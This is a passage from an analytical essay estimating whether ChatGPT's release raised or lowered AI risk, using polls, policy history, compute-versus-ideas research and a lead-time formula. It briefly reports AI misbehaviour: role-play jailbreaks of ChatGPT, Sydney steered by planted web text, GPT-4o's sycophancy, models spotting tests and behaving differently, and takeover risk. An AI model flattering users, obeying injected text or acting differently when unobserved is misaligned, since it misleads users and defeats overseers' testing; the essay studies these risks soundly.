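However, many people think that alarm simply follows visible capability. Ngo observed that people tend to take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. His examples were the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became more worried as they came to believe that AGI might be near. He concluded that the wave of interest in regulation hadn't been feasible before ChatGPT. But if an impressive machine changes people's minds, it doesn't much matter which company builds it. The commenter with the two models made this point by calling the alarm already "on the tech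 tree", a term from strategy games for the sequence of inventions a player works through.

A later product might even have caused a bigger scare. The public met GPT-4 after fifteen weeks of getting used to ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had been the first good chatbot most people tried, the jump from earlier chatbots would have been larger, so OpenAI's earlier release may have made the alarm come sooner but also made it milder.

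Capability alone probably isn't enough to alarm the public, though. One participant in a related debate imagined a history in which ChatGPT arrives and everybody concludes that AI is helpful, safe and easy to align. Respected scientists see no reason to warn of extinction, the labs dismiss the idea, and the British government holds a summit about innovation. If that could easily have happened, much of the credit for the alarm belongs to the people who interpreted ChatGPT for the public. Nearly all of them would still have been there to interpret a Google chatbot a year later.

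A critic replying to Critch's post accepted that ChatGPT had raised awareness of the risks, but thought the hype had also attracted a great deal of funding, mostly for making AI more capable. A supporter of OpenAI asked whether the concern was possible without the hype, since it was a large part of why people were concerned. The supporter thought the hype and the concern were both bound to come at some point, and that it was better to have them early, while there was more time to rein AI in.

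That answer works only if the alarm and the money were both bound to come. If each would have arrived N months later without the release, the formula above applies and the public gains some warning. But if the alarm was inevitable and some of the money wasn't, the release could have shortened the lead time, and the critic is right to be unhappy.

### What the polls recorded

Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years are rare, because most surveys cover a single moment. The most useful exception is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which reports six rounds of answers on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026) break the answers down by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

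| Survey date | More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, adding a description of AI as computer programs that learn tasks people normally do. The latest round surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a 14-point jump in under eight months is far too large to be due to chance.

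Pew carried out its December 2022 round from the 12th to the 18th, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. More than a million people had already tried the chatbot, but concern was almost the same as a year earlier. The jump came afterwards, in a period that also included the Bing chatbot, Bard, GPT-4 and much frightening commentary. Since Pew didn't ask again until the end of July, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT and how much to GPT-4.

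The earlier trend doesn't show when the alarm would have come without ChatGPT. Concern rose by one point in the thirteen months before the December survey, and at that rate it would have reached 52 percent in about 2038, nearly fifteen years later than it did. But that projection assumes that nothing else would have raised concern, even though GPT-4 was three months away and Google had a chatbot of its own.

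International surveys show a similar pattern. Ipsos asks people in about thirty countries whether products that use AI make them nervous. The share who agreed rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The set of countries changed between rounds, which could explain some of the rise. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) calls the introduction of ChatGPT an "earthquake" and reports that attitudes haven't shifted much since.

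A more detailed survey found much less change. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes towards AI and animals, questioned American adults in 2021 and 2023. Only nine of its 93 comparisons between the two years were statistically significant, although people did feel more threatened by AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which uses the same surveys, reports that the 2021 round had 1,232 respondents and took place about seven months before the news stories about a Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. The 2023 round came about eleven months after those stories began and four months after ChatGPT. Any change between the two rounds could therefore be partly due to news about LaMDA, a chatbot that most of the respondents had never been able to use.

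None of these surveys has a control group, because no comparable country missed the news about ChatGPT. Even a perfect experiment showing that ChatGPT caused the whole 14-point rise would measure only a downstream effect. It couldn't measure *a*, which is how many months later Google, Anthropic or OpenAI itself would have caused a similar rise with something else.

The surveys also mostly measure general worry about AI rather than fear of catastrophe. Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life may be thinking of homework or deepfakes. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) reports 37 percent for the same question in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. The June survey had only 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about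 four points, so the rise from March is uncertain. There is also no figure from before ChatGPT. Still, fear of extinction seems to have been about as common five months after ChatGPT's release as it was more than two years later, so if this fear is the alarm that matters for catastrophic risk, it came early and didn't keep growing.

### What governments did, and how much of it lasted

Congress reacted more sharply than the public. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), 18 witnesses appeared at congressional hearings about AI in 2022, 131 in 2023, and still 102 in 2025. By 2025 companies supplied more than a third of the witnesses, up from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018, so the count measures attention to AI but not necessarily worry about it.

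Scientists and executives gave politicians public warnings to react to. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, recounts that the pause letter called for a six-month halt to the development of more advanced systems. The letter came out eight days after GPT-4 and asked labs not to train anything more powerful than that model. A much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, which Altman signed, followed on 30 May and called for action on the risk of extinction. The pause letter's organisers could have written much the same letter if ChatGPT had never come out, though fewer people might have listened.

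In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Days later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Both events came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and they probably would not have happened so soon if the public had not been able to use a capable chatbot.

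Much of the American part didn't last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued, and replaced it with a policy of removing barriers to American dominance in AI. At the Paris summit that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. Karnofsky had written in *We’re Not Ready* that he would consider a pause in AI scaling a bad thing if it rested on executive orders the next party in power was likely to overturn, had spotty enforcement and left hardware and algorithms free to improve. Biden's order, though far from a pause, also depended on who was president.

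This complicates the lead-time formula, which treats every month of warning as equally useful. If the alarm had come a year later, Biden's order might have come in October 2024, just before the election, or not at all. The earlier alarm gave a sympathetic administration an extra year to act, but its main measure still had little time to have any effect.

Legislation lasted better. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 the following month. ChatGPT made the European rules more urgent, but some version of the law was coming anyway. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT was released.

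The number of AI laws passed by US states each year has kept growing. The previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and the 2026 edition counts 150 in 2025. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but states kept passing them. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found more than 100 new ones by 1 July. Most state AI laws cover things like deepfakes, chatbots for vulnerable people and labels on AI-generated images. These laws show that politicians now pay attention to AI, but few of the laws would do anything about an AI that escaped human control.

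### What GPT-5 did to the alarm

A disappointing release might reduce public alarm, if visible progress can raise it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after years of anticipation, and the launch went badly. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question didn't work properly, users ran into tight limits, and many disliked the new personality. GPT-5 was also a refinement of existing models rather than the much larger model people had come to expect when the version number went up.

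Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had changed the conversation about regulation, and that GPT-5's reception "might have undone much of that work". Its main evidence was that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI" and had called predictions of mass job losses as overhyped as AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, feared that decision makers in Washington would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled. At least one policy watcher did lose confidence, judging by the title of a Bloomberg Government piece, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*.

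Transformer pointed out at the time that this impression was wrong. On METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing exponential trend. People were judging progress by how a product felt to use, and ordinary users who already had a good chatbot couldn't easily notice the improvement.

There is good evidence that some people in Washington felt reassured after GPT-5 launched, but very little that they did anything differently as a result. The warnings appeared soon after the launch and were mostly predictions. Sacks belonged to an administration that had been cutting back AI rules since January, so GPT-5 may only have given him another argument for a position he already held. The order against state AI laws came in December, but an attempt to ban such laws for ten years had already failed in the Senate in July, before GPT-5 came out. California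 passed SB 53 less than two months after the launch.

Even a temporary lapse in attention would reduce the value of an early alarm. Suppose a release brings the alarm forward by twelve months and dangerous AI forward by four, but the public and politicians then lose interest for six months when they otherwise wouldn't have. The release has then added only two months of public and political attention before dangerous AI arrives. An alarm that starts too early may also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

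### Whether the politics of 2026 comes from ChatGPT

If public unease fell after GPT-5's release, it has since recovered. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. In the same poll, reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

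This second rise began more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, so it is unlikely to be a delayed reaction to the launch. The pattern by age supports this. McClain and Park found that concern among Americans over 30 rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, while concern among younger adults has kept rising. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42 to 55 percent among people under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. The overall figure was 52 percent in both years, even though the age mix of those who were worried changed considerably.

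The public's worries have also changed, and some of them, such as higher electricity bills, can trouble people who have never used a chatbot. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts, and 21 percent named job losses.

Newer models have also given the US government cause for concern. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in 2026 because the government wanted time to assess what the model could do. Officials had already restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 over its hacking abilities. These interventions are some evidence against Karnofsky's view that government action depends mainly on calendar time, since an administration that had spent more than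 a year removing AI rules could act quickly once a capability alarmed it.

ChatGPT and the releases that followed it that winter probably explain why about half of Americans were already uneasy by the summer of 2023. Later events do more to explain what Americans are angry about in 2026 and why officials now intervene in releases. Even if a slower series of chatbots had left the public unconcerned through 2023, fears about jobs, electricity and hacking would probably have alarmed it by 2026, so *a*, the time by which ChatGPT brought the alarm forward, is about three years at most. Some of those fears might also have come later without ChatGPT, though, because it helped to attract the money that built the data centres.

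## Whether an earlier release gives safety researchers more usable time

Some researchers had worked on AI risk for years before ChatGPT came out, so they didn't have to wait for public alarm. But they needed AI systems they could do useful work on. Their usable preparation time starts when they get the first of those systems. If someone brings those first systems forward by *u* years and dangerous AI forward by *d* years, usable time grows by *u* − *d*, just as lead time grows by *a* − *d*.

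### If only computing power mattered, or only ideas

In the replies to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the commenter who thought OpenAI had shortened timelines by 3 to 7 years described two simplified worlds, which have different consequences for safety research. In the first, the arrival of dangerous AI depends only on when computing power becomes cheap enough, so building GPT-3 and GPT-4 early gives researchers models to study without reducing the time they have. The commenter called OpenAI's work "strictly good" in this world.

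In the second, progress depends on a series of steps, so a company that takes one step early also makes the last one happen sooner. Some steps are discoveries, such as the transformer or RLHF, and others are increases in scale, such as going from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Suppose, with invented dates, that useful models would have appeared in 2023 and dangerous AI in 2035, but a lab builds the models three years early. If dangerous AI still arrives in 2035, researchers can study the models for fifteen years instead of twelve. If dangerous AI also arrives three years early, they still get twelve years with the models but lose three years of working without them. People disagree about how useful those three years would have been.

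### What the measurements show

The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second, but some later evidence points the other way. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to computing power. Improvements shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, while the computing power behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high, because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2, when GPT-4 was already out and stronger. The study also relies mainly on one benchmark and ends only six months after the first reasoning model came out.

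Other estimates give ideas a larger share. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, at about 3.5-fold a year. Its guess for the further gain from better methods was 4.5-fold a year. Because these gains multiply, the share from ideas is calculated with logarithms as ln 4.5/(ln 3.5 + ln 4.5), or 55 percent.

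Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. If computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, that range means better software accounts for between 36 and 76 percent of progress.

"Ideas" here includes much work on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same results with a twelfth of the computing power, and better model designs reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. But Patel and Han thought the new designs were mainly valuable for letting labs use much more computing power without training breaking down.

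Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that the effects of ideas and computing power are hard to separate. The switch from an older network called the LSTM to the transformer, together with a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. However, the largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the 88 percent figure depends on extrapolating far beyond that size.

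Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes experiments as a possible bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that research effort can easily replace computing power under one model, but can hardly replace it under another, where progress depends on experiments at the scale of the best current systems.

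OpenAI's record shows how much a new idea can matter. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a capability scale to GPT-4o's 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which also takes computing power.

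A more basic problem with the first world is that labs have obtained more computing power mostly by spending more. That world has a fixed date for dangerous AI because a chatbot can't do much about the price of computing power. But Redwood Research split the 3.5-fold annual growth in computing power into a 2.6-fold rise in spending and a 1.35-fold improvement in what each dollar buys. Falling prices therefore explain about a quarter of that growth, and about 11 percent of all progress once better methods are included. A popular product can attract the money and ideas behind the rest.

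If a lab builds useful models three years early, and everything except the price of computing power then stays three years ahead, dangerous AI arrives about two years and eight months early and researchers gain about four months of usable time. That is close to the worst case, because it assumes nobody else would have closed any of the gap. Still, the commenter seems to have been right that the real world is nearer to the second scenario.

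### What the years before language models were worth

Another participant replied that OpenAI's decision to pursue language models may have taken little useful time from researchers, because most work done before those models would have been a dead end. Earlier writers on alignment tended to assume that an AGI would behave like an ordinary computer program. One of their thought experiments was the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that grants its user's requests in ways the user may hate. The participant thought that a pump run by something like a language model would probably carry out requests as the user intended.

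According to another reply, usable time should be counted from when researchers can make real technical progress. Without language models, that point might not have come until just before AGI, or at all.

Paul Christiano's experience partly supports this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls a 2017 attempt to apply RLHF to an LSTM language model, which didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had also hoped that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would start to work on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Still, the early work on this general approach, which he first wrote about in 2015, was useful, since labs later used RLHF to train their chatbots.

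Some research may also take many years, whatever models are available. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with an invented case where aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can divide up 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time to solve these problems, even if the same change gets all 900 shareable person-years done. The example doesn't show that alignment contains any such problem, but if alignment does, better models to study may not make up for the lost years.

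In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued that people working far ahead of a danger can't see it clearly and may waste their effort, but that choosing a direction and building up a field are worth more when done early. On this view, a year without language models was worth something, though probably less than a year with them. In the worst case above, researchers lose three years without models and gain four extra months with them, which is worthwhile only if a year with models is worth at least nine years without. Christiano pointed out that few people were working on AI risk in 2018, which makes such a high ratio conceivable, but it is still a strong assumption.

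### Four ways language models and dangerous AI could be related

The participant who restarted the clock also listed several ways in which language models might be connected to AGI. They have different consequences for usable time:

| Relation | Usable time if OpenAI builds language models early |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI might have come without any language models before it | Longer, if researchers would otherwise have had nothing useful to study |
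| Language models always come a fixed number of years before dangerous AI | Unchanged |
| The gap varies, and OpenAI made it wider | Longer |
| The gap varies, and OpenAI made it narrower | Shorter |

The participant guessed that the fixed gap was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the development of AGI themselves. If so, OpenAI gave researchers no extra usable time. The first relation would give them the most, but it seems unlikely because Google was building large conversational models by January 2020. The gap would be wider only if OpenAI sped up language models more than it sped up what came next. Given the money that followed ChatGPT, it is hard to believe that this accounts for more than a small part of the gap.

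### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reason to doubt that holding back helps. He argued that if researchers avoid making models useful, people keep underestimating them, which slows progress for a while but leads to faster and more abrupt change once people discover their mistake. Holding back creates an overhang, which is capability that is already possible but that nobody has yet built, used or noticed. He made the same argument about spending, and thought it much safer for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because labs that are still spending little when the danger is close have more room to scale up suddenly.

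The argument depends on his belief that most effective safety work will happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, where researchers could study real cases of deception or reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted). A sudden rush would shorten the period when such systems exist but aren't yet catastrophic.

However, the usual way to remove an overhang is to make progress. If investors see from a chatbot what language models can do and pay for bigger ones, the overhang shrinks because AI has advanced. Christiano claimed that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down, not all of them.

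The overhang does harm if it lets the field make up the progress it missed during a delay. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 units of progress away. With an early release, the field covers 2 units a year and gets there in ten years. Without it, the field covers 1 unit a year for two years, until something else prompts it to speed up. If it then moves at 2 units a year, dangerous AI takes eleven years, a year longer than with the early release. If the overhang instead lets the field move at 3 units a year until it catches up at the end of year four, dangerous AI still takes ten years.

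In both cases the field covers the last 4 units at 2 units a year, so researchers have two years with the most advanced systems. They have less time only if the rush is still going on when those systems appear. At 3 units a year, the last 4 units would take sixteen months.

Withholding ChatGPT would have kept the public unaware of AI's progress for another fifteen weeks if GPT-4 had then alerted them, or for perhaps a year if they had waited for another company's release. If dangerous AI was still many years off, the industry had plenty of time to adjust to such a small shock. The overhang argument is much stronger against a long delay, or one that comes shortly before dangerous AI.

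OpenAI may have had a large overhang more recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested, without claiming to be certain, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used spare computing power. If this explanation is right, the delay ended in the kind of rush Christiano expected, though OpenAI hadn't been holding back out of caution.

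Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss has raised the same worry. Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: labs would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic has objected that labs could spend the wait finding better ways to train, in which case they would build up an overhang while keeping to the limit.

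### What researchers had before ChatGPT

Most of these arguments are about when a language model is built, and releasing ChatGPT didn't change that date. Researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots to study, and outsiders had been using text-davinci-002 through OpenAI's API for months. OpenAI added text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF, a few days before it released ChatGPT.

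One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying. Another, who had tried conversing with text-davinci-002, thought ChatGPT was clearly better. Outside researchers therefore probably gained little from ChatGPT that they couldn't already get from text-davinci-003. They also didn't get the model's parameters, which they would have needed to study its inner workings.

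A critic of the release argued that safety researchers knew about these models and were already doing good work on them, so ChatGPT only left them with less time. The critic accepted that it had helped alignment research somewhat, but didn't see researchers doing things very differently because of it. For people who already had access, *u* is close to zero and usable time shrinks by *d*, the timing shift, which is 1 to 4 weeks by Christiano's estimate and 8 to 16 weeks by Oliver Habryka's. The release could have made up for those weeks by drawing more people into the field, at least for research that more people can speed up.

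### What public use revealed

Public use can also expose problems that researchers wouldn't have found on their own. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and disclosed his financial interest in it, wrote in November 2023 that it was "pretty hard to overstate the safety information gain" from releasing ChatGPT and the API. He had changed his mind, having once told Sam Altman that releasing anything was a terrible idea. But he was defending Altman's record, and he didn't name anything that OpenAI had learned. He wrote mostly about a different benefit, public involvement.

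Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were sharing prompts that got round its safeguards, often by asking it to play a character who had none. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said it had used lessons from ChatGPT and from its own adversarial testing to improve the new model's behaviour. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, it could not have learned those particular lessons in time to use them in GPT-4. It would probably have learned similar ones from GPT-4's first users, a few months later and with a more capable model.

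Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, could search the web, and users tried to steer it by planting text for it to find. A participant in the RLHF discussion pointed out that standard tests, which use fixed sets of ordinary tasks, didn't cover this. One person thought Sydney's bad behavior showed what happens without RLHF, while others blamed poor training data. Outsiders could see the failure but couldn't settle its cause, because they didn't know how Microsoft had trained the model.

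In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Alignment researchers had long feared that a model trained on human approval would learn to win approval instead of being helpful, and this was a mild case. The problem didn't show up in the trial because people liked being flattered, and it became obvious only when users began posting their conversations.

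Observing models in real use may become more informative as tests become less reliable. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. A model could then behave well in tests and differently in real use. A company could release a chatbot like those of 2023, see what went wrong and withdraw it, but this is a much worse way to learn about a model that could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

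## Adding the effects up for ChatGPT

Whether ChatGPT's release reduced AI risk depends on how it changed when the public became alarmed about AI and when dangerous AI will arrive, and on whether it made rivals less careful. It hardly changed when researchers first had useful models to study, so the estimate below leaves that effect out. Nobody has measured the size of most of these effects, so the estimate is only an illustration, but it shows how much each number would have to change for the net effect to switch from good to bad.

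### The formula

Let v₀ be the amount by which a typical month before the alarm reduces the chance of catastrophe, and v₁ the amount for a month after it. If a release brings the alarm forward by *a* months and dangerous AI forward by *d* months, and rivals' lower care adds *h* to the chance of catastrophe, then

Impact = v₁(*a* − *d*) − v₀*a* − *h*

The term v₁(*a* − *d*) is the value of the change in lead time. The term v₀*a* is the value lost from the period before the public took notice, when some researchers were already at work. An earlier alarm shortens that period by *a* months.

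The formula doesn't double-count *a*, even though *a* appears in it twice. In the invented example, the alarm comes 12 months early and dangerous AI comes four months early. Counting from the date of the early alarm, the world without the release has 12 months before its alarm and 120 after it, while the world with the release has none before and 128 after. The difference is 8v₁ − 12v₀, which is what the formula gives.

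The harm from rivals needs to be counted more carefully. If Google skips a month of testing, any effect on the date of dangerous AI belongs in *d*, and only the faults that the testing would have caught belong in *h*. The effect of the money that ChatGPT attracted also belongs in *d*. *h* excludes any carelessness that GPT-4 would have provoked anyway a few months later.

### The sum for fifteen weeks

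Suppose that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have caused the same alarm on its actual release date, which makes *a* about 15 weeks. For *d*, the table uses two estimates from the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*: 1 to 4 weeks from Paul Christiano and 8 to 16 weeks from Oliver Habryka. Suppose also that a week before the alarm is worth a fifth as much as a week after it, and that *h* is zero. The last column gives the impact in post-alarm weeks, the number of extra weeks after the alarm that would do as much good.

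| Dangerous AI arrives earlier by | Change in lead time | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano, low) | +14 weeks | +11 |
| 4 weeks (Christiano, high) | +11 weeks | +8 |
| 8 weeks (Habryka, low) | +7 weeks | +4 |
| 12 weeks | +3 weeks | 0 |
| 15 weeks (*d* equal to *a*) | none | −3 |
| 16 weeks (Habryka, high) | −1 week | −4 |

On these assumptions, the release helped if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than 12 weeks. Christiano's entire range is below 12 weeks and Habryka's includes values above and below it, though neither man drew this conclusion himself.

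The row for 15 weeks is the case the anonymous objector to Critch had in mind, where the scare comes at the same stage of AI progress either way. Lead time doesn't change, so the formula reduces to −v₀*a* − *h*, which is negative if the time before the alarm was worth anything. The objector's conclusion therefore follows from the premise, and the dispute is about whether *d* was as large as *a*.

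If ChatGPT merely brought forward excitement that GPT-4 would have caused anyway, it probably wasn't. In that case *d* is *a* × (1 − r₁/r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the pace of progress before and after the excitement. Putting this into the formula, with *h* still at zero, gives

Impact = *a* × (v₁ × r₁/r₂ − v₀)

The release then helps if v₀/v₁ is smaller than r₁/r₂, however long the wait for a substitute would have been. If the excitement made progress 50 percent faster, a week before the alarm has to be worth less than two-thirds as much as a week after it for the release to help. If v₀ is a fifth of v₁, the release does harm in this way only if the excitement made progress more than five times as fast.

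The 15-week value of *a* is uncertain, though. Pew found no real rise in concern two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the pause letter and Altman's testimony to Congress both came after GPT-4. The value holds only if GPT-4, arriving without ChatGPT before it, would have taken about as long to alarm people as ChatGPT did. If the alarm would have come only five weeks later without ChatGPT, the release helps only if *d* is below four weeks. If GPT-4 was what frightened people, and would have done so just as fast without ChatGPT, *a* is zero and the release only lost time. If the public would instead have gone a year without a substitute, the break-even value of *d* rises to about 42 weeks, although *d* itself would probably be larger too.

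### What a month before dangerous AI is worth

The ratio of one to five is an assumption, but several people have published views comparing early time with late time, and most think late time is worth much more. Christiano, replying to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* in early 2023, thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to catastrophe. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thought a pause in AI development would be "plausibly" ten times more beneficial once AI could help solve the problems people were pausing for.

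Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that having two years rather than two months for certain alignment tasks could make an enormous difference once AI can automate AI research. Progress would be fastest then, an AI might be able to hack the servers it runs on, and politicians would have much clearer evidence to act on. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can work on the real system. In his model, safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about a year, and then at roughly its earlier rate. He chose those rates because they seemed plausible, so his results illustrate the idea but don't test it.

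The person Davidson was answering objected that an early pause could make a later one more likely and more useful, by setting a precedent and building the institutions for it. If so, early months have value that shows up only later, and a ratio of one to ten undervalues them.

Using a flat price per day assumes that v₀ equals v₁, so the earlier alarm adds no value and any acceleration is a loss. In *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, for example, a commenter discussed a figure of $0.5 billion for postponing misaligned AI by a day, and warned that charities couldn't keep paying that much if they had many chances to do so. At that price, Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks would be worth $3.5 billion to $14 billion.

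Christiano, Davidson, Shulman and Bostrom compare times by how advanced AI is, whereas the formula divides time at the public alarm. On the assumption above, the weeks just after ChatGPT's release came after the alarm, but they were still early by these writers' measure. One participant in Davidson's exchange thought that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. If that is right, v₁ was small in 2023, and the gains in the table are small too.

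The result also depends on when the lost weeks fall. If ChatGPT sped up research only in the winter of 2022–23, AI went through the later stages sooner but at its usual pace, and researchers lost no time with the most dangerous systems. If ChatGPT raised the pace permanently, some of the lost weeks come from the final stage. Suppose they all do, and that a week there is worth five times v₁. The 15 weeks of earlier alarm are still worth 12 post-alarm weeks after subtracting their old value, but each week of *d* now subtracts the value of five post-alarm weeks. The break-even point drops from 12 weeks to 2.4, which is within Christiano's range.

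### Which assumptions reverse the answer

The next table keeps *a* at 15 weeks and gives the largest *d* at which the release still does no net harm. The harm from rivals, *h*, is also measured in post-alarm weeks.

| Value of a week before the alarm, relative to one after | *h* = 0 | *h* = 4 weeks | *h* = 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 13.5 weeks | 9.5 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| One-fifth | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
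| One-half | 7.5 weeks | 3.5 weeks | harmful at any *d* |
| Four-fifths | 3 weeks | harmful at any *d* | harmful at any *d* |

Assuming no harm from rivals, Christiano's estimates imply a net benefit from the release if a week before the alarm was worth less than 73 percent of a week after it. Few people who have written about the question seem to put the ratio as high as 73 percent. Habryka's estimates are less favorable, since even his lowest figure implies a net harm once the ratio passes 47 percent.

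The answer is much more sensitive to *h*. To see how large *h* would have to be to cancel the benefit of extra time, we need to estimate how much each week lowers the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the 68-point gap evenly over ten years gives 0.13 percentage points a week. At that rate, the 8 to 11 weeks gained by Christiano's estimates would lower the risk by 1.0 to 1.4 points, so rivals' carelessness would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by about a point to cancel the benefit. But much of Greenblatt's gap comes from political will and effort, so time alone surely lowers the risk by less. If time accounts for a tenth of the gap, an *h* of 0.10 to 0.14 points is enough.

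Suppose there are ten years between the alarm and dangerous AI, and the release makes each week in that period 2 percent less useful because companies have become more careless or lobby harder against regulation. The loss is about ten weeks, as much as the release gains on Christiano's estimates. A 2 percent change could easily happen without anyone being able to detect it, for instance if looser reviews like Google's became a habit.

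Habryka similarly worried that regulating AI would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft committed to it. Someone replied that very large companies often welcome rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, and that sudden breakthroughs might increase public support for regulation.

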